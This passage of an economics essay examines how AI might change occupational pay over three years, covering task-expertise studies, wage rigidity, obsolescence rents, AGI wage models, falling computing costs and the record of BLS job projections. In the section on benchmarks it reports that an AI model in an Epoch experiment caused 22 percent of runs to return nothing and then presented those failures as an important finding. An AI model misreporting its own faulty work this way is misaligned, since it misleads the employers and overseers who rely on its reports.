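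Losing easy tasks therefore has two opposing effects on pay. When Autor and Thompson separated removed tasks from added ones, they estimated a coefficient of 0.147 on the expertise gained through removal and −0.230 on the share of tasks removed. If these estimates are right, removing a few tasks raises pay only if those tasks are more than about 1.6 standard deviations (0.230 / 0.147) easier than the occupation's average task. File clerks lost 13 percent of their tasks, and the lost tasks were about 1.8 standard deviations easier than average. Over four decades, their pay is predicted to rise 3.4 percent from higher expertise and fall 3.0 percent from having fewer tasks. The estimate for the share of tasks removed is imprecise, though, and the true effect of having fewer tasks could be zero.

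These are correlations, and a task can disappear from a description for reasons other than automation. Autor and Thompson addressed this by focusing on routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that programmers can put into software. They had the AI model GPT-4.1 classify every task. About half of the 1977 tasks were routine, compared with 66 percent of those removed by 2018 and 17 percent of those added. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Relative pay rose in occupations that would have gained expertise and fell in those that would have lost it.

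The employment results in this test are weaker. Across all 300 usable occupations, the predicted change in expertise has almost no relationship with employment. The expected negative relationship appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out the four occupations with the steepest job losses, including telephone operators. Automation probably went furthest in these occupations, so they matter to anyone who thinks AI could go as far. The pay results are similar with or without those four.

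Part of the change in average pay may also come from changes in who works in the occupation. Autor and Thompson found signs of both this and changes in the pay of workers already there, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two.

### From four decades to three years

Expertise has changed slowly, with most occupations in the study gaining or losing less than 0.3 standard deviations per decade. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations predicts a rise in relative pay of about 5 percent over ten years, or 1.6 percent over three. The three-year rise is smaller than the sampling error in a three-year comparison for an occupation the size of computer programmers.

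Changes in expertise also explain little of the variation in pay growth between occupations, about 4 percent of what remains after allowing for broad occupational group and the number of tasks. A forecaster who knew every change in expertise in advance would reduce their typical error by only about 2 percent (1 minus the square root of 0.96). This must be partly because the measure of expertise is crude, but forecasters don't have a much better one.

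AI could change occupations faster than computers did. If an occupation gained or lost a standard deviation of expertise in three years, the same estimates would imply that pay would rise or fall by about 18 percent. But the data can't show whether pay would adjust that quickly. When work becomes harder, qualified people may be scarce for years, which could raise pay early. When it becomes easier, new workers can enter only after employers relax their requirements, and in licensed occupations only after the law changes.

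The larger difficulty is knowing in advance which tasks AI will take over. The routine-task test comes closest to a real forecast because it uses only tasks that existed in 1977. But it relies on knowing that computers would replace routine work, an idea that Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in 2003, more than halfway through the period. A forecaster today could combine expertise scores with AI exposure scores for individual tasks, but exposure scores differ most from one another for the desk jobs for which the forecast matters.

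Even a correct list of the tasks AI will take over may not settle whether pay rises or falls. Suppose an occupation has five tasks with difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and AI takes over the two easiest and the hardest. The average difficulty of the remaining tasks rises from 3 to 3.5, so the regressions predict higher pay. But the hardest remaining task is now a 4, so more people can enter the occupation, and the formal model predicts lower pay. The earlier automation of routine tasks gives little guidance here, because AI can also learn work that nobody knows how to write rules for.

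In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply their theory to AI and accept that nobody can predict exactly which occupations will do well. They argue that pay for senior software engineers will probably rise because AI takes over their easier work, such as routine debugging. They expect starting pay for junior engineers to fall because AI takes over writing basic code, which is the expert task at that level, although more people may enter the field. A forecast for "programmers" as a whole would average these opposite effects. The prediction for senior engineers depends on AI not taking over system design, which is their expert task.

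The direction of pay in an occupation can also change over time. In warehouses, computer systems first removed the tasks that required thought, which made the jobs easier to fill, and pay fell. Autor and Thompson expect robots to remove much of the physical work next, leaving fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. If they are right, a forecast that projected the past fall in pay forward would be wrong, even if it explained that fall correctly.

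### Employers stop hiring before they cut pay

Pay can also hold up when the remaining work is no harder than before, because employers rarely cut current employees' salaries. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) uses records from ADP, which ran payrolls for about an eighth of the US workforce between 2008 and 2016. The records list base pay (the contracted wage or salary) separately from bonuses, and they avoid the errors that survey respondents make when they misremember their pay or hours.

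In an average year, employers cut base pay for 2.4 percent of the workers who stayed with them, left it unchanged for about a third and raised it for the rest. If the chance of a cut were the same each year and independent of earlier cuts, about 7 percent of workers who stayed would have at least one cut over three years. Cuts became more common during the Great Recession of 2007–09 but still affected only 6.6 percent of salaried workers.

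Other research finds that pay cuts are more common. Elsby and Solon, in *How Prevalent is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, reviewed studies from several countries based on payroll records and pay slips. In periods of low inflation, 15 to 25 percent of workers who stayed in their jobs typically had a pay cut from one year to the next. Much of the disagreement may come from how studies define pay. When Grigsby and colleagues included bonuses, the share of workers with a pay cut rose from 2.4 to 16 percent.

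Wage rigidity can also weaken in a severe shock. According to *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021), US employers made as many pay cuts within three months in 2020 as in the whole of the previous recession. Most of the cuts affected high earners, which matters for AI because many of the most exposed occupations are well paid. The cuts were relatively short-lived. They were also concentrated in firms that were losing many workers, so they do not seem to have replaced job losses.

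An employer that needs fewer programmers can avoid cutting salaries by not replacing those who leave. If a tenth of its programmers leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have 27 percent fewer after three years without layoffs or pay cuts. This is one reason researchers have studied payroll records on young workers since 2023. Hiring freezes work less well when demand falls faster than people leave. The same is true across a whole occupation, because people are less likely to leave when no other employer is hiring.

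### Who leaves a shrinking occupation

Changes in the mix of workers can also push up average pay in a shrinking occupation. Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2024), in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality*, used German administrative records that follow individual workers and found that, in every occupation, people who had just entered or were about to leave earned less than those who stayed. This holds down average pay in growing occupations, which take in many entrants, and raises it in shrinking ones.

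To correct for this, Böhm and colleagues separated average pay into two parts:

average pay = price of a unit of skill × average skill per worker

Suppose weaker demand lowers the price of skill by 4 percent, while departures and reduced hiring raise average skill by 5 percent. Average pay then rises by 0.8 percent (0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008), even though a worker whose skills have not changed earns 4 percent less.

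In an earlier version of the study, Böhm and colleagues reported that pay showed no relationship with employment growth when it was not corrected for workers' skills. The estimated price of skill, however, tended to rise in growing occupations and fall in shrinking ones. This supports the standard view that weaker demand lowers what employers will pay for a given worker, and it means that stable average pay is poor evidence that demand has held up. But nobody can observe the price of skill directly, so the correction depends on a model of how people acquire skills and choose occupations.

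About 40 percent of the selection effect reflects age, because people entering or leaving an occupation have had less time to build up skills. The rest comes from workers responding to changes in pay and to other events in their lives. Adjusting an occupation's average pay for age would therefore remove less than half of the distortion. The selection effect also counts against Autor and Thompson's interpretation of the 39 percent rise in accounting clerks' pay. Some of that rise may have come from less skilled clerks leaving, which would raise the average even if employers paid no more for a given level of skill.

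### Higher pay for a job that may disappear

Fear of automation can raise pay before the automation arrives. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models people who work for two periods and choose an occupation at the start of the first. If they think a new technology may soon destroy the demand for an occupation, they will enter it only for higher pay, and the extra pay is the obsolescence rent.

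Suppose other jobs pay $50,000 a year throughout a career. In the threatened occupation, there is a 30 percent chance that pay will fall to $30,000 for the second half of a career, and workers cannot switch. Ignoring interest, a young person will enter only if its current pay, w, satisfies:

w + 0.7 × w + 0.3 × $30,000 = $100,000

The solution is about $53,500, or 7 percent more than the $50,000 that other jobs pay. A worker who is halfway through a career and able to change jobs has less to lose, because they may retire before the technology spreads, so the occupation is attractive to them at any wage above $50,000. The workforce therefore shrinks and gets older while pay rises.

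When the technology arrives, pay falls below its long-run level because workers already in the occupation cannot leave quickly. It then recovers somewhat as fewer new workers enter. The rent that compensates workers for this risk depends on how hard it is to change occupation. If everyone could switch freely, there would be no risk to compensate them for.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these ideas on teamsters, who drove teams of horses before motor trucks spread. The United States had only about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910 but more than a million by 1920. From census records, they estimated that the number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. Young men were less likely to take up the work between 1910 and 1920 than in the previous decade, while the oldest workers were more likely to. Decline alone would not easily explain why older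 men started driving horses late in life.

The pay data come from union wage scales in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco. Relative to wages in similarly paid trades, teamsters' wages were 8.1 percent higher in 1919 than in 1913–16, but they then fell 19.8 percent in a single year and had not clearly recovered by 1931. A 1916 forecast that teamsters' relative pay would be lower would have been wrong for 1919 but right for 1920.

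This evidence is only suggestive and comes from one occupation. The rise to 1919 is only marginally significant, and the First World War may have increased the demand for teamsters. Cavounidis and colleagues doubt that the war explains the pattern, because rail freight volume was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. Employers may also have paid more because the remaining drivers were older and more experienced. Union scales may not reflect what most teamsters earned, since fewer than 30 percent could have been union members in 1920.

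A second test compares Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation with employment and earnings growth in the 301 largest US occupations from 2005 to 2019. In an occupation rated certain to be computerized, employment grew about 3.5 percent a year more slowly than in one rated at no risk, and weekly earnings grew about 0.4 percent a year faster. From 2013 to 2019, the earnings difference was about 1.1 percent a year. Cavounidis and colleagues then excluded occupations that computers might already have damaged, keeping only those that had grown before 2013 and did not shrink sharply afterward. Among these, the earnings difference after 2013 was about 0.7 percent a year, or 2 percent over three years.

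Selection could explain part of this. In data on individual workers, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics more than halved the earnings effect for the full period and left it statistically insignificant, but the effect for 2013 to 2019 hardly changed. However, many of the occupations Frey and Osborne considered risky were low-paid, and rising minimum wages and low unemployment were also lifting low pay in those years. Fear of computers may therefore have had little to do with the faster growth in earnings.

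When pay rises while employment falls, the forecast depends on the reason. If the remaining work has become harder, the higher pay may last. If workers are avoiding the occupation because they expect it to disappear, pay may collapse when the technology arrives. If less experienced people have left, average pay may have risen without anyone getting a raise. The age of new entrants helps to identify fear of obsolescence, because people close to retirement have less reason to stay away. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, for example, entry into truck driving shifted toward older workers relative to similar occupations, although the evidence on drivers' pay was mixed.

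### How relative pay can fall without pay cuts

Pay can still fall relative to prices or to pay in other occupations, because an employer that won't cut salaries can give smaller raises or none. The table shows how an occupation's pay would change over three years if pay elsewhere grew 4 percent a year and prices rose 3 percent a year.

| Annual raise in the occupation | Nominal pay | Real pay | Relative pay |
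|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +12.5% | +2.9% | 0 |
| 2% | +6.1% | −2.9% | −5.7% |
| None | 0 | −8.5% | −11.1% |

Employers can make average pay noticeably lower by freezing pay for only some workers. About a third of workers who stay in their jobs already get no raise in a given year. If AI doubled that share to two-thirds and the others still got 4 percent raises, average pay for these workers would be about 4 percent lower after three years than it would otherwise have been.

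The bottom row also gives a rough limit on how far real pay can fall in three years for people who keep their jobs, if employers never cut base pay. The limit is 8.5 percent with 3 percent inflation and 5.8 percent with 2 percent inflation. Pay freezes alone are therefore unlikely to produce the 12.8 percent fall in the worst case of the earlier exposure calculation, unless inflation is higher.

Workers who change employers have less protection from wage cuts. Grigsby and colleagues found that 38 percent of them moved to a lower base wage. Employers can also reduce pay by cutting bonuses, especially for high earners. Bonuses make up about 10 percent of annual earnings for workers near the 95th percentile of base pay, so removing them would cut total pay by about a tenth without lowering salaries. OEWS data would not show most of that loss.

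Employers may also offer new staff less, but there is evidence that starting pay is not much more flexible than other pay. Grigsby and colleagues compared people who changed jobs with similar workers already at the new employer, and found that the two groups' pay moved almost identically through the business cycle. That evidence comes mainly from experienced workers during a recession and recovery, so it does not show how employers would set pay for graduates if AI could do most of the work they are hired for.

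## The view that past automation is a poor guide to AI

Most evidence on automation and pay comes from technologies that took over some tasks and left the rest to people. A worker who lost one job to a machine could usually find another that machines could not do. AI may come to do most kinds of work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. Estimates from earlier technologies would then be a poor guide, and so would official job projections, which assume that technology will advance much as it has before.

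The supply and demand formula gives an idea of the size of the error. In the earlier example, AI cuts demand for programmers by 15 percent, the demand elasticity is 1, the supply elasticity is 2, and pay falls 5 percent. This assumes that pay in the jobs programmers could move to does not change. If AI lowers pay in those jobs by 6 percent, fewer programmers leave, and their real pay falls by (15 + 2 × 6) / 3, or 9 percent. Their pay relative to those other jobs falls only about 3 percent. A forecaster relying on past automation would have predicted a 5 percent fall in both real and relative pay, underestimating the first and overestimating the second.

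If AI cut demand by 15 percent in every occupation, moving to another occupation would not help anyone, and pay would fall by the full 15 percent unless cheaper production or new investment raised demand again. Economists have built models of the whole economy to study whether those forces would be strong enough.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modeled wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They treat work as many small tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over the simplest first. The tasks complement one another, so when machines do more of their tasks, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But as fewer tasks are left for people, more workers compete for each one.

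If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and nothing else about productivity changes, the model's wage equation simplifies to:

wage = (1 − a)² / (a² / k + (1 − a)²)²

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines can do, and k is the amount of capital (machines and computers) per worker, measured so that one unit can do as much work on those tasks as one worker. The wage is a multiple of what workers would earn with no automation. The equation applies until a reaches k / (k + 1). Past that point, there are too few tasks that only people can do to occupy everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and the wage is 1.

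| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital per worker | Wage with 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.16 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 3.54 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If capital stays at 3 units, the wage more than doubles by the time machines can do half of all tasks, then loses the whole gain by the time they can do 75 percent. If capital instead grows from 3 to 8 units as automation rises from 50 to 75 percent, the wage rises from 2.25 to 3.54. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, but once machines can do every task, no amount of capital keeps the wage high.

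The long-run result depends on an assumption about the most complex tasks. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, a range they took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete (Korinek 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*). Wages can also fall in an economy that never fully automates, if machines take over tasks faster than capital accumulates.

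These scenarios are not forecasts, because Hinton's range is one person's judgment and nobody has measured how complex the hardest human tasks are, as the model defines complexity. In the model, all workers also earn the same wage and can move freely to any remaining task, so it cannot predict that programmers will do worse than nurses.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studied where wages settle once AI can do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's model, people and computers can both do each kind of work:

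amount of work done = human labor + computing power used / computing power needed per unit of work

As computing power expands, the economy automates all "bottleneck" work, which growth cannot continue without. People may keep some "supplementary" work, which growth does not depend on. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that computing power may go to critical work, such as reducing existential risks, and that much of today's work may never be automated.

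Keeping such a job would not protect its pay. Restrepo concludes that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is what that computing power could earn in its best alternative use. Suppose the computing power that could replace an accountant for a year would earn $30,000 elsewhere. Employers would not pay an accountant more than that, because they could use the computing power instead. If accountants earned less, employers would compete for them until pay reached about $30,000.

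In this model, labor's share of national income falls toward zero because output keeps growing with computing power. Wages do not fall to zero, and they could end up above or below today's level, depending on how much computing power each kind of work requires and what that computing power is worth in other uses. The analysis covers the long run and does not say when wages would reach their final level.

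### How soon the cost of computing could limit pay

The same argument implies a ceiling on pay in a single occupation, even if AI cannot do all other work. If AI can fully replace an hour of someone's work, employers will not keep paying much more for that hour than the cost of the computing that could replace it.

That cost may fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests in mathematics, science and games. Epoch AI, the research group that published the work, puts the average fall at 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

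Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour, close to the current average, and the computing that fully replaces that hour costs $5,000 today. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it will be $385 after one year, $30 after two and about $2 after three. The time until it matches the programmer's pay is:

years = log(computing cost today / hourly pay) / log(yearly fall in cost)

This gives log(100) / log(13), or 1.8 years. The table shows the results for other starting costs and slower price falls. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the yearly fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

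| Computing cost of an hour's work today | Years to reach $50, 13-fold yearly fall | 4.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| $5,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| $50,000 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

If prices keep falling at the average rate, AI that costs a thousand times as much as the programmer today would be cheaper than the programmer within three years. The starting price therefore matters less than whether any AI can do the whole hour's work. The price trend doesn't show whether one can, because it covers only scores that some model has already reached.

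Having people check the AI's work can keep the cost well above the price of computing. If an engineer paid $80 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour of work the AI replaces, that hour costs at least $20, however cheap the AI is. If only programmers can do the checking, then AI has not fully replaced them and the ceiling does not apply. Their pay would depend on how much checking employers need and how many people can do it.

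Computing power is also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. If employers tried to replace millions of workers at once, they would bid up the price of computing, which would raise the ceiling on wages. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best models are already too expensive for many tasks.

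Even if the ceiling were far below current pay, salaries would not fall to it immediately, because employers would probably stop hiring or lay people off first. Freelancers have much less protection because they renegotiate their price with every project.

### A benchmark score is not a job

The calculation treats benchmark scores as equivalent to hours of paid work. Epoch AI tested this assumption by giving models tasks that its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grading the results by the standard it expects of staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

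A score of 65 percent does not mean that AI can replace 65 percent of an employee. The top two models in an earlier round of the test also averaged 65 percent, yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employer who can't trust the output still has to pay someone who can notice such mistakes.

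The test may also understate how much of the work AI can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, average scores could stay below 100 percent while AI takes over more of the staff's work.

AI succeeds less often in tests of longer projects, but its success rate on one such test has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects well enough that a paying client would accept the work. The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The odds of success rose about sevenfold, from 0.026 to 0.188. Another such rise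 in the odds would bring the rate to about 58 percent, though two results are too few to establish a trend.

The same model did much worse on a test of office projects that would take people several weeks and involve thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. It met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Anthropic has since released better models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

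These results suggest that the ceiling does not yet apply to most whole jobs. It could apply sooner to tasks that employers can buy separately, such as making a chart or writing a short piece of code.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Even AI that could do a whole job would lower pay only once employers or their competitors used it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

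*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity, which did little for factories' productivity for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around it. If AI spreads the same way, forecasters can still learn something from earlier automation, because the limits on how fast employers reorganize work have not changed much.

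The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to many AI company leaders, who predict a century's progress within a few years, and also to some of the industry's strongest critics. A good economic argument supports part of this view. A new company can build its work around AI from the start, so it has nothing to reorganize. If it takes customers from older firms by charging less, demand for the older firms' workers falls even if those firms never adopt AI.

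Kapoor and colleagues do not see the obstacles as permanent either. For example, they want researchers to ask whether drug testing could be faster, instead of assuming trials will always take as long as they do now.

The strength of each side's case varies by occupation. Licensing and liability protect doctors and lawyers from rapid replacement, and some rules restrict legal advice from AI. Programmers have much less such protection, and computers can check much of their work. Evidence that hospitals are slow to change is therefore a weak reason to expect programmers' pay to hold up.

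### Why the dispute matters less at three years than at ten

Suppose AI does 3 percent of an occupation's work after one year. If the pace depends on organizations, that share might grow by 3 percentage points a year. If it depends on AI's capabilities, the share might double every year. After three years, AI would do 9 percent of the work in the first case and 12 percent in the second. After ten years, it would do 30 percent in the first case and all of it in the second.

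The earlier formula for displaced work converts these shares into changes in pay. With a cost saving of 30 percent, a price elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 2, pay falls by 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23 percent, for each 1 percent of work displaced.

| Share of work AI does after one year | What sets the pace | Share after three years | Change in pay after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Organizations | 9% | −2.1% |
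| 3% | AI's capabilities | 12% | −2.8% |
| 12% | Organizations | 18% | −4.2% |
| 12% | AI's capabilities | 48% | −11.2% |

The forecasts in the first two rows differ by 0.7 percentage points, too little for OEWS to detect in an occupation the size of computer programmers. A three-year forecast is nearly the same whichever side the forecaster takes. At ten years, one side expects a moderate fall in pay, while the other expects AI to do the entire job, in which case the cost of the computing needed to do it would cap pay.

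The last two rows differ by 7 points, because AI has taken over four times as much of the work by the end of the first year. The dispute therefore matters for three-year forecasts in occupations where AI already does a substantial share of the paid work. Even in those occupations, the full difference might not show up within three years, because employers are reluctant to cut pay and OEWS data lag.

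A sudden improvement in reliability could have a similar effect. As long as a person has to check everything, AI that improves from 65 to 82 percent of an employer's standard may save some time without replacing anyone. If it then met the standard consistently, employers could stop checking and hand over whole tasks within months, especially where they already use the software and no law requires a person to sign off.

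AI could also speed up its own development by automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' research papers. If experts began to accept agents' research, forecasters would have more reason to expect capabilities to jump within three years, but they would still have to judge how quickly employers would respond.

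## How earlier forecasts of declining occupations turned out

All three views of pay depend on forecasting which occupations will need fewer people, and how soon. Few forecasts of occupational pay are old enough to check, but the US government has published job outlooks since 1946, and economists have compared many of them with what happened. Some well-known private forecasts of automation are now old enough to test too.

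### How the government projects jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with the whole economy and works down to occupations, as Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, explains. It first projects population, GDP and the share of people in the labor force. It then estimates how much each industry will sell and how many workers the industry will need for each unit of output. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table called the National Employment Matrix. In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of workers in scheduled air transportation, and pilots made up 16.1 percent. In symbols:

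jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (output × workers per unit of output × the occupation's share of the industry's workers)

Suppose banks and hospitals each employ 1,000 people, and accounting clerks make up 10 percent of bank staff and 4 percent of hospital staff, or 140 clerks in all. Suppose also that BLS expects banks to shrink to 900 workers and hospitals to grow to 1,200. If the clerks' shares stay the same, 138 clerks will have jobs. If BLS expects software to reduce their share of bank staff to 8 percent, the number falls to 120. That one judgment about how banks will use clerks accounts for 18 of the 20 jobs lost. Veneri (1997) found that judgments of this kind caused the largest errors in the projections for 1984 to 1995, as they had in earlier rounds.

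The newest round, BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), came out in August 2026 and runs to 2035. BLS projects that total employment will grow 3.5 percent over the decade, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous one. Office and administrative support has the largest projected loss, at 752,100 jobs or 4.0 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations are projected to grow 7.3 percent, down from the 10.1 percent BLS projected a year earlier.

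For these figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, reasoning that employers take time to work out how to use new technology. It acknowledges that its methods would be unlikely to produce reasonable results if technology advanced much faster.

BLS also assumes full employment in the final year. If AI made workers in every industry equally more productive, the projections would show higher output and the same number of jobs in each occupation. Jobs would move between occupations only if AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, and BLS has no data to estimate those differences. The projections are not evidence against mass unemployment from AI, because the method assumes it won't happen.

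BLS does adjust its projections for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence that AI will affect them. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how it did this for 2023–33. BLS projected 4.4 percent fewer insurance claims adjusters, because AI can estimate repair costs from photographs. It projected 17.9 percent more software developers, even though much of their work is suited to AI, because cheaper software could attract more customers. It also projected 17.1 percent more personal financial advisors, because older clients tend to have complicated finances and little trust in automated advice. Each figure depends on how far demand for the service will make up for the hours AI saves, which is also the unknown in the earlier pay formula.

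With the 2025–35 round, BLS also published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which place each occupation in one of four groups from low to very high exposure. BLS ranked all occupations on three published scores of what AI could do and two of how people use it. It then found each occupation's median rank on the two kinds of score and used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment or wages. The three scores of what AI could do reflect its abilities no later than mid-2023, so the categories, published in August 2026, partly describe AI that was three years old.

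### How accurate the projections have been

BLS checks its projections once the final year has passed. It compares them with a no-change model, in which every occupation keeps its starting share of all jobs. The error is the absolute difference between each occupation's projected and actual share, added up over all detailed occupations.

| Projection period | Direction right | BLS error (percentage points) | No-change error | Reduction in error |
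|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

The first row comes from BLS's evaluation of its 2008–18 projections. The other two come from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports for 2012–22 and 2014–24. The direction figure refers to individual occupations in the first row and to groups of occupations in the other two.

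Getting the direction right 86 percent of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because most occupations grow when the economy does. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so someone who predicted growth for every group would have been right about 82 percent of the time.

BLS projected about 9.8 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation, while the no-change model, which uses no knowledge of industries or technology, would have misplaced about 10.6 percent. The 9.8 percent is half of the 19.6-point error because each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation where the projection was too low and once in the one where it was too high.

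BLS also overestimated overall growth in one period and underestimated it in another. It projected that occupations would grow by an average of 10.1 percent from 2008 to 2018, and they grew by 6.7 percent. For 2014 to 2024 it projected 6.5 percent, and they grew by 12.9 percent. When BLS underestimates growth by that much, an occupation that it correctly expected to decline relative to others can still gain jobs.

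Maxim Massenkoff, who co-wrote Anthropic's study of observed exposure, compared government outlooks for occupations from the 1940s to the 1990s with what later happened to employment. His main result was that employment grew by 57 percent over two decades in the third of occupations with the best outlooks and by 12 percent in the third with the worst, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money.

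The outlooks were therefore informative, but the gap between the two groups opened slowly. After two decades, the first group had grown about 40 percent relative to the second (1.57 / 1.12 = 1.40). At a steady rate, the gap would have been about 5 percent after three years. Even the occupations with the worst outlooks grew on average, so a poor outlook indicated slow growth more than decline.

Massenkoff also found that much of the official outlooks' accuracy came from past trends. Occupations that grew quickly in one decade tended to grow quickly in the next, and the outlooks were only slightly more accurate than extending each occupation's existing trend. This is a weakness for forecasting the effects of AI, because a forecaster needs to know when a trend will break.

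### Why the projected changes look too small

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction of change right but underestimates, by a factor of two to three, how much the mix of jobs will change. The extreme case is data scientists, whose numbers BLS projected would grow by 23 percent. Heppner puts the actual growth at 553 percent. Some of that growth may be reclassification, because data scientists did not have their own category in the main BLS survey until 2021.

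Doubling or tripling every projected change to correct for this would be a mistake, because Atalay found that the projected differences between groups of occupations were about the right size on average. He compared the 2010 projections with growth in the employment shares of 100 groups up to 2019, and did the same for 99 groups from 2000 to 2010. A group that BLS projected to grow 10 percentage points more than another grew 10.8 points more on average in the later period and 9.4 points more in the earlier one.

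The projections still explained only 25.6 percent of the variation in growth in the later period and 16.3 percent in the earlier one. Together, the two sets of figures show how widely actual growth varied compared with projected growth:

spread of actual changes / spread of projected changes = slope / √(share of variation explained)

This ratio is 1.079 / √0.256, or 2.1, for 2010 to 2019 and 0.937 / √0.163, or 2.3, for 2000 to 2010. Both are within Heppner's range. Actual changes were more than twice as large as projected ones because many came from events that BLS did not foresee, which helped some occupations and hurt others. Doubling the projections would have added error without predicting any of those events.

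A forecaster who used the 2010 projections would have had a typical error about 14 percent smaller (1 minus the square root of 0.744) than one who expected every group to grow at the average rate. The advantage is probably smaller for a single occupation, because Atalay combined related occupations into groups. Atalay notes that forecasts of all kinds perform worse at the more detailed level, which separates programmers from software developers.

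### The forecast that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

The best-known forecast of automation is a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. With advice from machine learning experts, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to distinguish the two groups using job characteristics from the O\*NET database. Safe occupations tended to require originality, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others. The algorithm then estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

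This method extends the experts' judgment to more occupations but does not test it. If the experts wrongly believed that computers could never negotiate, the algorithm would give a low probability to every occupation that involves a lot of negotiation.

Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of computerization was above 70 percent, and they calculated that 47 percent of US jobs were in such occupations. The figure counts every job in a high-risk occupation, so an occupation with 100,000 workers adds all 100,000 to the total at a probability of 71 percent and none at 69 percent. Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could technically do, and they did not try to predict how many jobs employers would cut.

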